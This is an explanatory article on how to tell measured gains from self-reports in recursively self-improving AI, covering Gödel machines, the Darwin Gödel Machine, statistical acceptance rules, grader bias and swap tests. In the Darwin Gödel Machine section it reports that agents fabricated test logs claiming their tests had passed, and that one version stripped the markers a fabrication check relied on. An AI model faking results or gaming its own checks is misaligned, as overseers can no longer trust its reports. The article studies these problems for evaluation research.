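# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: Telling Measured Gains from Self-Reports, and What ARC-AGI Can Show

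## What recursive self-improvement means, and what a self-report is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes lasting changes to itself that make it better at making further changes. Researchers have written about the idea since the 1960s, at first speculating about machines that design machines and lately treating it as something to build and measure. People who talk with chatbots and companies that use AI to develop AI now use the phrase too, and some in both groups say it is already happening.

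Two cases show how much such reports can differ. In the first, a person talks with a chatbot every evening for a week, and on the seventh evening the chatbot writes that it has evolved, that it now reasons more deeply, and that it has grown past what its makers built. Posts on OpenAI's user forum describe similar cases. *ChatGPT Sentience, Identity, Emergence* describes a chatbot whose tone and style "organically evolved over time", and *My ChatGPT Displayed AGI Qualities* reports that a chatbot named Elliot "exceeded his original programming".

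In the second case, a program rewrites its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a simple coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it run commands and edit files. Over 80 rounds, versions of the agent rewrote that program, and the researchers scored the new versions on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. They then tested the best version on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises they had not used in the search. It solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. When they searched on Polyglot and tested on SWE-bench instead, the gain was much smaller, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

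The chatbot's message could sound fluent and sincere without showing whether the system can solve any problem it previously failed. The coding agent made no announcement, but Zhang and colleagues counted the tasks it solved before and after the changes, using problems that had no influence on those changes.

### From speculation to proof to testing

The classic form of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but not to expect the improvements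 to stay as large. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the sequence could continue indefinitely and still level off. Good also did not explain how a machine would do any of this, and Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, that his proposal had no mathematical or algorithmic framework.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved through play, but its method of learning stayed the same. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, went further by storing its rules of thumb for solving problems as code that it could generate, alter and test. Ren and colleagues repeat a 1987 criticism by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. With chatbots, too, it is often hard to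 tell how much of an improvement comes from the system and how much from the person guiding it.

Schmidhuber's own answer was to hand the judging to mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that starts with two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the costs of computation and whatever the designer knows about the environment. A utility function sets the goal. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment to the end of its life:

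$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the last step, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over the environment's possible responses.

The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof. Once it proves that making a particular rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program alone, the machine carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. This condition is strict because leaving the program alone keeps open every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting.

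The machine has to pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that some useful rewrites may be unprovable for this reason. A real machine with limited time and memory would miss more of them. Zhang and colleagues consider the proof requirement impossible to meet in practice. In their example, a seemingly useful tool for running tests can suit a coding agent in one set-up but confuse it in another. Nobody has axioms for a large language model that would let them prove beforehand whether the tool will help. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system makes a change, runs the new version on some tasks and checks the score.

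Testing new versions by trial made it practical to build self-improving programs, but it doesn't guarantee that each new version is better. A version may do well on fifty tasks by luck, or through a trick that works only on those tasks.

### Four kinds of change

People use "improve" to describe very different changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 114 studies of self-improving systems and sorts these changes into four kinds.

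- A task-local correction changes the answer to the task at hand and nothing else. A user objects to a sum, the chatbot redoes it, and the next user gets the same mistake.
- A persistent change alters something that the system retains and that affects later tasks. It may be the weights (the numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned), the instructions, the memory, the tools or the surrounding code.
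- A structural change alters the improver, which is the part of the system, or the procedure, that proposes changes.
- A criterion change alters the evaluator, or the definition of success.

A single system can make several of these changes at once. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the agent that solves programming tasks also edits its own code, so when it gave itself a finer editing tool, the change was both persistent and structural.

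Only structural change is distinctively recursive. A system with a fixed improver can still get better round after round, as Samuel's program did, and Chen and colleagues remark that many useful systems are of this kind. But these systems lack the loop in Good's argument, where the thing that gets better is also the thing that does the improving. Structural change is necessary for this loop but not sufficient, since a system that edits its improver may make it no better, or worse. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher score on coding tasks indicates more skill at self-editing, because editing one's own code is a coding task. That is plausible, but coding scores don't measure self-editing directly. Even their system could change only part of itself, because the procedure that keeps an archive of old versions and picks which one to modify next stayed fixed.

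When scores keep rising, criterion change is the explanation to check for. If a system alters its own judge between rounds, early and late scores are no longer on the same scale, and Chen and colleagues point out that the change in the judge alone can then produce the rise. Something similar may happen over a week of conversation if a user starts by asking whether the answers are right and ends by asking whether they are profound.

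### What a chatbot can keep

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a model inside a larger piece of software, so a claim that "it" has changed could refer to any of several parts. The harness is the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and attempts. Ren and colleagues call it a scaffold.

| Part | What it is | Can a conversation alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that result from training | No |
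| Current conversation | The text of the exchange so far | Yes, with every message |
| Saved memory | Notes that carry over into later chats | Yes, if the user has memory switched on |
| Instructions | Standing directions from the company, and custom ones from the user | Not by itself: the company or the user edits them |
| Harness code | The program that assembles the prompt, fetches memories and runs tools | No: the company's engineers write it |

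Ordinary chatting does not change a model's weights. However, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. Any effect on the weights would then appear in a later model trained on them, and would not be specific to that user's chatbot.

The text a model receives can change how it answers, because the model computes each reply from that text as well as from its weights. If a user corrects its method on one problem, it may well do the next one properly, as long as the correction remains in the conversation. Memory extends this effect across conversations. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it selects what seems relevant to the reply. A newer version of its memory, which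 began to reach paying users in the United States in June 2026, revises its notes without being asked. OpenAI calls this "dreaming", and the technology news site Thurrott quotes the company as saying the system can "automatically curate memories in the background by referencing chat history".

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes memories that "evolve with your interactions", so a chatbot that claims to have evolved is correct in the modest sense that its notes about the user have grown.

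Better notes could make an AI system better at solving problems. Ren and colleagues count memory and prompts, which are typically faster to change and easier to undo than weights, among the proper targets of self-improvement. A memory full of worked methods might well raise a score. But OpenAI judges its memory system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A chatbot can do well by those standards, for example by remembering that its user is vegetarian, without getting better at solving problems.

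A system can still improve while its weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues used frozen models, so all of their gain came from the harness. Their agent was allowed to rewrite its own harness, and test scores guided the search towards better versions. A consumer chatbot in conversation normally has neither that permission nor test scores to guide it. Perhaps the closest it comes to altering its own improver is saving a memory about how to save memories, such as an instruction to record methods that worked. That would be a structural change only in a limited sense, and someone would still have to show that it helped.

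OpenAI's settings also offer a rough way to find out where a change is stored. A temporary chat in the "Unpersonalized" setting uses no existing memories or custom instructions. If the new personality is absent there, it most likely came from saved text.

### Reports, scores and who makes them

A self-report is a statement by a system about its own abilities, actions or changes, such as "I have evolved" or "I fixed the bug and ran the tests". Checking a self-report requires evidence from outside the statement. For problem-solving ability, that evidence usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

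A self-improving system's development score is the score it uses to decide which changes to keep. This score tends to overstate performance, because the search selects for whatever raises it. In the search that Zhang and colleagues ran on Polyglot, performance on the 50 tasks used to choose changes rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the best version scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. A held-out task is a test task that played no part in choosing any change, version or setting. The 28.9% mentioned at the start came from held-out tasks, since the search that produced that version had used only SWE-bench.

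A score also depends on both the model and the harness. Zhang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 SWE-bench tasks in both their starting harness and their evolved one. It solved 19.0% of the tasks in the first and 59.5% in the second, so the improvement came from the harness rather than the model.

ARC-AGI is a family of benchmarks made up of puzzles and small interactive worlds. The test-taker must work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples or by trying things. Its designers meant it to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before, so it is an obvious way to test a claim that a system has become more intelligent.

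Such claims come from the model, its user and its maker, and each is in a different position to know whether they are true. The model generates its account from its weights and the preceding text, as it does all its output. This process doesn't guarantee that the account matches what happened inside the system, so how often it does has to be measured.

The user sees real answers over a long period, which gives their report some weight. But users also learn to ask better questions, companies replace models with little notice, and a user may repeat the model's own account as if it were an observation. *My ChatGPT Displayed AGI Qualities* reports that the chatbot, Elliot, had dreamlike experiences while the user was logged out. The user couldn't have observed Elliot then, so unless they inferred the experiences from later replies, the report can only have come from Elliot.

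The maker has the logs, the weights and the means to run proper tests, but also has a product or reputation to protect and can choose which numbers to publish. Zhang and colleagues are makers in this sense, just as OpenAI is. They released their code, so others can rerun the search, although a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs a lot in fees to the companies whose models it uses.

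## What evidence each kind of claim needs

Zhang and colleagues' coding agent roughly doubled its score on exercises that its search had not used. That result supports the claim that the final agent solves more programming tasks than the original. It does not show whether the agent improved steadily, whether a second run of the same search would produce an equally good agent, or whether later versions were any better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues call a claim about the finished system a product claim and a claim about how it improved a process claim. They separate one product claim from four process claims because each needs different evidence. Two of the process claims need a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems they produce.

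| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system outperforms the initial one | Scores for both systems on held-out tasks, at the same test budget, from a grader that does not share the development judge's errors | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes; held-out tasks marked by a grader with the same bias |
| Accumulating gains: performance rises as changes build up | A held-out score for each retained version, on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round; a held-out test at the end only |
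| Repeatable gains: the process yields gains when it runs again | Two or more full reruns from the same start, with held-out scores and the spread between runs | Several tests of one finished system |
| Better improver: a later improver produces better systems than an earlier one | A swap test, with held-out scores for the resulting systems | A better final product; a longer series of gains; the ability to edit the improver |
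| Compounding: the improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few successful rounds |

The process claims do not each depend on the one before. A process may deliver the same final gain every time it runs without improving at every round. A later improver may be better than an earlier one even if the run that produced it shows no steady gains, perhaps because the system was already near the top of the scale. A study that claims only a better product needs only the evidence in the first row, and a system with a fixed improver can meet the requirements in the first three rows.

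Showing that a gain is repeatable takes a lot of compute, because each rerun repeats the whole search. Testing one winning agent ten times shows only how much that agent's score varies, not whether another search would find an equally good one. Two full reruns show only that the gain occurred twice. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the chance of any gain at all, and how precisely they are estimating it.

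The same distinctions apply to what a chatbot writes about itself. "I now reason more deeply" is a product claim, which a before-and-after test on held-out problems could support. "I am getting better at improving myself" is a claim about the improver, and no score for the chatbot's answers would be enough to support it.

### How chance produces a rising score

Suppose a program proposes changes to itself, scores each new version on a fixed set of development tasks, and keeps any version that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues show that even if none of the changes helps, the program will accept some and report a gain.

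They write the development score of a version $c$ as

$$r(c) = u(c) + e(c)$$

where $u(c)$ is its true performance and $e(c)$ is an error due to luck. If no change helps, $u$ is the same for every version, and luck alone decides which version scores highest. Once the program has $i$ scores, including the original's, each of the $i$ versions is equally likely to hold the top one. The chance that the newest version holds it is therefore $1/i$. The first proposal brings the number of scores to two, so the program accepts it with probability 1/2. It accepts the second with probability 1/3 and the ninety-ninth with probability 1/100. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of accepted changes among $N$ proposals:

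$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}$$

If every idea were useless, the number of accepted improvements would still average about 4.2 for 99 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. A log with four accepted improvements out of 99 attempts is therefore not enough to show that any of the ideas worked.

The false gain can be large. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best development score will exceed the original's by $\sigma m_{N+1}$ on average, where $m_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. An agent with an even chance of solving each of about 280 tasks has a score with a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs. Since $m_{100}$ is 2.51, 99 useless proposals would raise its development score by an average of 3 × 2.51, or about 7.5 points, while the expected gain on held-out tasks would be zero.

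This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the held-out test's errors average out to zero whichever version wins. In real systems, the errors are usually not independent, because all the versions face the same development tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every version benefits and none overtakes another for that reason. With perfectly correlated errors, the program would accept no useless changes. The 7.5 points are therefore a reference value, not a prediction for any particular system. The effect does occur in practice, however. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system that automates research on training models, whose developers retested 23 of its best-scoring versions. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

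Researchers can also measure the false gain directly by rerunning the whole process with changes that cannot help, or with the feedback shuffled so that it no longer shows which changes worked. Any gain that remains did not come from learning. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) used this kind of control on a system in which a language model chose which laboratory samples to label next and how to edit a predictive model. The full system ranked samples no better than a control that made random edits. The difference was −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.018, and the full system did better on 20 of 36 assays. When the samples were chosen at random, though, the language model's edits beat making no edits by 0.043, so a null result for a whole system does not show that none of its parts work.

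Repeated testing on the same data was a practical concern before self-improving agents existed. *The Ladder* (2015) describes how Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, splits its test data into a part that supplies the public leaderboard and a private part that decides the final ranking. Competitors can inflate their public scores by repeatedly adjusting their entries to them, and forum users complained about this.

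Researchers have found less damage from reusing test sets than worst-case theory predicted. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The models kept almost exactly the same order on the new images, and each percentage point gained on the old test sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar finding by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues that public scores on Kaggle were a remarkably good guide to the private ranking. But *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows some competitions with wide gaps between public and private scores.

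This is good evidence that a test set can be reused without being ruined, and a reason not to dismiss every gain on a familiar benchmark. It is weaker evidence about self-improving systems. The scores of image classifiers from different years can differ by many points, so a little overfitting doesn't change their ranking. A self-improving system compares each version with a near-copy of itself, often on far fewer tasks, and may keep or discard a version because of a one-point difference.

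### Rules for accepting a change

The simplest remedy is to require more evidence before keeping a change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a useless change can get through. The system may pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round. It may run so many rounds that a useless change eventually passes by chance. Or it may learn from earlier results on the test set and propose candidates that suit those particular tasks. Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with the first two but not the third, because they assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data.

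The REUSE rule limits what the system can learn from the test set. The part that proposes changes can use separate development data without limit, but from the test set it receives only the decision to accept or reject, never a score or a list of failed tasks.

The decision itself rests on the tasks where the old and new versions differ, a method that would also suit a before-and-after test on puzzles. Suppose the new version solves 12 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 4 that the old one solves. If the two were equally good, each of these 16 tasks would be a coin toss, and the new version would win 12 or more about 3.8% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single test. REUSE is stricter, because it has to cover every comparison the run might make. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance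 of

$$\text{allowance} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)} \times \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} \times \frac{1}{H \times K}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the total risk the user will accept, and the first two fractions spread it over rounds and acceptances. $H$ is the number of decision histories that could have led to this point, which is $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to place the acceptances times $K^p$ ways to choose the winners. The remaining $K$ accounts for the current candidates. Counting histories works because the proposer receives only the decisions. For any given history, its next candidates don't depend on the individual test tasks, so an ordinary test is valid, and the allowances for all possible histories sum to at most $\alpha$.

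With $\alpha$ at 5% and eight candidates per round, the significance threshold for a comparison in the first round is about 0.16%, and the result of 12 against 4 fails to meet it. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, the threshold has fallen to about two in a billion. The probability of getting all heads halves with every coin toss, so around thirty tasks that only the new version solves, with none lost, would be enough.

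Sun and colleagues tried the rule on a program that learns to classify types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. They repeated each run 30 times and used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which accepted changes were real improvements. With a test set of 2,000 examples, the worst of the ordinary rules accepted 89 changes that brought no improvement, out of about 429 (20.7%). REUSE accepted no such changes. A conventional correction that divides the 5% evenly among all possible comparisons also accepted none, but its final system improved by only 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE.

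The false acceptances did little harm in these results. The simplest rule, which kept the best-scoring candidate whenever it beat the current system, accepted 75 useless changes and still finished with a gain of 7.04 points, as good as REUSE. Its reused test set overstated the gain by only 0.43 points, and by 0.15 points when the researchers enlarged the set to 10,000 examples. Most of its mistakes must have been small, or later changes made up for them. For a claim about the final product, the strict rule therefore added almost nothing here beyond what a held-out test would have provided. The strict rule matters more to anyone who counts accepted changes as evidence that gains accumulate, because nearly one in five of the changes the simplest rule accepted was useless.

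One classification task is narrow evidence, and mistakes can do more harm in other tasks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested acceptance rules on agents that edit their own harness, using two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Under a rule that kept every higher-scoring update, 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior, and the largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points. Their rule, TRUST, cut these figures to 2.78% and 0.05 points.

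TRUST gives a weaker guarantee than REUSE. REUSE limits the chance that a run accepts even one useless change, while TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm, and the user decides how much loss is acceptable. This allows TRUST to accept more useful changes. Its guarantee also depends on a correction for reused data, whose strength the user sets in advance. If reuse causes more bias than the correction allows for, the guarantee no longer holds. REUSE doesn't require the user to guess the size of this bias, but it needs a test set that was not used in development and that represents the tasks the claim is about.

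*SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, is an earlier rule that shows how far these guarantees are from Schmidhuber's. It replaces his proof that a rewrite is worthwhile with a statistical certificate, and divides a single error allowance across the whole run. Its theorem bounds the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help, but does not guarantee that the system will find a good change or accept one it finds.

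### When the grader shares the judge's bias

Held-out tasks protect against luck, but not against bias in the grading. Many systems use a language model as the judge during development, and such judges have biases that may favour answers that are long, plausible or similar to their own. A system that keeps whatever its judge scores highly will increasingly produce the kind of answers those biases favour. If the final grader shares the biases, testing on new tasks does not help, because the system answers every task in the same style.

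Chen and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $b$ be the development judge's bias in favour of a system, and let $\lambda$ measure how much of that bias the final grader shares. If the grader's remaining errors average out to zero for every system the process might select, then

$$E[\text{measured gain}] - E[\text{true gain}] = \lambda \, E[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)]$$

where $s_0$ is the initial system and $S_{\text{final}}$ the final one. Suppose the judge gives the initial system 2 undeserved points for confident prose and the final system 12, and suppose the true gain is 1 point. A grader that shares 60% of the bias will measure a gain of 1 + 0.6 × 10, or 7 points. The development judge itself would measure 11, and a grader with unrelated errors would measure 1. Adding more held-out tasks would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

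Using a grader from another company may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model was trained to satisfy its own judgment. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20 in all three runs. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three.

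To measure how much bias a grader shares with the system it grades, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, such as running the code, comparing answers with a fixed key, or asking experts whose agreement with one another they have measured. Chen and colleagues recommend checking the grader against this reference on outputs produced after the system has improved itself. A grader that agreed with experts on the original system's answers may no longer agree with them after the system has spent a hundred rounds learning to produce answers the grader scores highly.

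Code and mathematics usually provide a reference for checking whether a system has improved. Open-ended conversation often lacks one, so it is hard to test whether a chatbot's reflections have become more profound. A second chatbot's assessment adds little evidence unless someone has shown that it doesn't share the first one's biases.

### What caused the gain

Even a real gain, measured by a reliable grader, may not come from self-improvement at all. A program that has tried 99 changes has used far more computation than the original system did, and extra computation alone can raise a score. For example, a system with a 30% chance of solving a problem has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. It then only needs a way to recognize the right answer.

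An equal-budget comparison tests whether a gain comes from recursion or just from the extra resources spent. Researchers spend the same resources without recursion, for example on repeated attempts by the initial system, on a larger search that starts from it, or on the same number of proposals from a fixed improver. They should name the resource they matched, since two systems that make the same number of proposals may use very different amounts of text, training or time. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) applied this idea to models that revise their answers over several turns. Feedback that a model wrote for itself helped little more than letting it revise without guidance, although feedback from the strongest outside models helped substantially more. When a chatbot reaches the right answer on its fourth attempt, the extra attempts alone may explain the improvement.

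Claims that an improver has become better are also hard to support, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose two versions of a coding agent, A and B, both score zero, A because it has no workable method and B because a typing error crashes it, although its method is good. Any improver will raise A's score by 0.1 on average and B's by 0.8, because the typing error is easy to fix. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the run will show gains of 0.1 and then 0.8, and the improver will seem much better even if it has not changed.

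| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The improver makes no difference in either column. But the two observed numbers would be the same if the early improver gained 0.1 from both versions and the later one gained 0.8 from both, and then the improver would explain the whole difference. Matching the versions by starting score does not help, because A and B both started at zero. The opposite error is also possible, because a system's gains may shrink as it nears the top of the scale even while its improver gets better.

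Chen and colleagues prove that more runs of the same kind cannot settle the question if the system's state fully determines which improver acts on it. Real runs may not fully meet this condition, because random differences sometimes bring different improvers to the same state. Chen and colleagues also assume that researchers can detach the improver and attach it to another system. Where this is possible, a swap test can directly fill in the missing cells of the table.

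In MetaRSI, a system whose improver can itself be revised, researchers had the original improver and the revised improver each work on a copy of the same released system, with the same budget and the same sealed data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. Both started from the same system, so an easier starting point cannot explain the difference.

Few studies run a swap test, and the results aren't always clear. In STOP, an earlier system that rewrites its own improvement program, the revised program helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that its swap test, with three runs for each improver, was inconclusive.

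Many researchers compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did. This shows whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison does not show that the later improver would do better than the earlier one if both started from the same system.

The details of a swap test depend on where the improver stores what it has learned. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a proposal for robots, proposes comparing the improver's current weights with its earlier weights if it stores its knowledge there, or its current memories with an earlier copy if it relies on saved memories. The base model, tools and budget stay the same. Even one repetition of the proposed test would require four trained robot learners and about 1,200 practice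 runs.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways to compare an old improver with a new one. Giving both the same experience shows which one uses it better. Letting each gather its own within the same limits also tests how well they choose what to gather. In both cases, the survey calls for reporting the absolute gains as well as the difference, because a new improver that lowers performance by 1 point still "beats" an old one that lowers it by 3.

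A swap test with a clear winner supports the claim that a system is a better improver, but not that its improvements compound. MetaRSI's 2.3-point advantage does not show whether the next revision would bring a larger advantage, a smaller one or none. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a standard closer to Good's original argument, under which each new system must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it, or a greater one with the same resources. It uses the term "recursive improvement" only for systems that do this over several generations.

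## Experiments on systems that change themselves

Most researchers who build self-improving systems test the finished system, but few test the process that produced it. To count how many do each, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the beginning of September. In 114 of the papers, a system proposed and kept changes and the researchers evaluated the result. In 90 of those, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

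| What the researchers reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another use of the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Test results for two or more reruns of the whole process | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Test results across rounds, among studies claiming that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 (60%) |
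| A swap test with identical starts and equal budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Twenty-seven studies ran some outside test but did not clearly keep it separate from selection. Fourteen used the test tasks to make choices, such as which saved version to report. Five used held-out tasks for only part of their main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the development tasks. Reruns are expensive and less common. Sixty-six studies reported a single run or did not say how many they did.

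The 26 studies that claim a better improver offer very little direct evidence that any improver got better. Of these studies, 23 ran a comparison, and 22 of those favoured the proposed method. But most of the comparisons tested something else, such as whether it helps to let the improver change over a whole run, or whether a system does better when its evaluator also adapts. Only four studies gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget. The later improver won in three of them, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results. One of the three, MASS, uses a single model as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Model judges scored its outputs higher, but its results on two benchmarks that run the code stayed flat.

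The census has a weakness of its own, because an AI assistant did the first round of coding. It read each paper and proposed every entry, citing the passage that supported it. A person who had not seen its entries then coded a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who did not know which entry came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of those and with the assistant on three. By that standard, the assistant got about 19% of the sampled entries wrong.

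The coding errors tended to make the studies look better than they were. In the human-coded sample, 41% of studies tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, compared with 64% of the studies without this human check. The true figure for the 90 studies is therefore probably below 60%. The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because a separate person coded all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier entries.

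The lack of a test does not show that a system would have failed it, and many of these papers were only weeks old. But older work shows a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues applied the same coding to 20 established studies that another survey had chosen as representative. A quarter of the 20 tested two or more reruns. Eight claimed a better improver, and of those only STOP ran a swap test that met the strict standard.

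### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive that begins with a single coding agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent examines a log of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature, and edits its own code to add it. If the resulting agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low.

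Unlike a search that always builds on the current best agent, this one keeps low scorers. A change that hurts at first may prove useful after a later change, and some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. This is a development score, so luck accounts for some of the rise, but it cannot account for most of it. If all 80 rewrites were useless and each new agent faced 200 tasks, the best would beat the original by about 7 points on average, not 30. The held-out gain on Polyglot is also evidence that the final agent is better.

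It is less clear how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from doing more work on each task. One feature the system discovered generates several solutions to a problem and chooses among them. Like the repeated attempts discussed earlier, this can raise a score without making any single attempt better.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-editing mattered by running a control in which the original agent made every edit. The edited agents could improve, but the agent editing them could not. This version also made progress, but it ended up performing worse than the full system. The result suggests that letting improved agents do the editing helps over a whole run, but the control is not a swap test. Skill at solving tasks may also be less closely related to skill at improving code than Zhang and colleagues assumed in their design. Chen and colleagues cite a later study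 of self-modifying agents in which an agent's own benchmark score could diverge from the performance of its descendants.

Some of the agents also fabricated test results, writing text that looked like the output of a testing tool they had never run and reporting that the tests had passed. The false log then became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

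Zhang and colleagues asked the system to modify itself to reduce the fabrication, and scored each version by checking the log for markers left by real tool use. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the check depended on, which is reward hacking. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent had become honest. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by reading the code the agent had changed.

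### AIDE² and its two loops

In September 2026, the company Weco AI released *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, which describes a system called AIDE². Weco builds research agents and uses one in production, so it is testing its own product. The paper is still more informative than most company reports because it includes outside benchmarks and a swap test.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code for a task, such as a program that trains a model, and a score to improve. It rewrites the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one solution. The agent sees only a public score while it works, and Weco grades the submitted solution on private data.

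In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version attempts every task, and its grade is the average of its private scores. It replaces the current best version only if its grade is higher.

The private data makes it harder for a research agent to succeed by fitting its solutions to the public score. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received grades had beaten the current best on the public score but not on the private one. The outer loop still uses the grade to choose among versions, so the grade is a development score.

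The main run lasted eight days. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs of the same procedure, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The paper presents the seven acceptances as a sustained trend of improvement, but the count is weak evidence for that. If no rewrite helped, a run of 99 proposals would still average 4.2 acceptances by chance, and would reach seven or more about 11% of the time. Three such runs would average about 12.6 acceptances in total, and the actual total was 13.

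The comparison is slightly biased against AIDE². Some of its proposals crashed and received no grade, and others were clearly worse than the current best, so chance alone would produce somewhat fewer than 4.2 acceptances on average. Luck alone could explain the 0.075 rise in the grade only if the grades of equally good agents varied by around 0.03 from one grading to the next. Even so, neither the number of acceptances nor the development score can establish that the agent improved.

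Weco tested agents from the main run on four external benchmarks that were not used to choose rewrites. Version 47 was the best agent found in the first half of the run, and version 85 was the final agent.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
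| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
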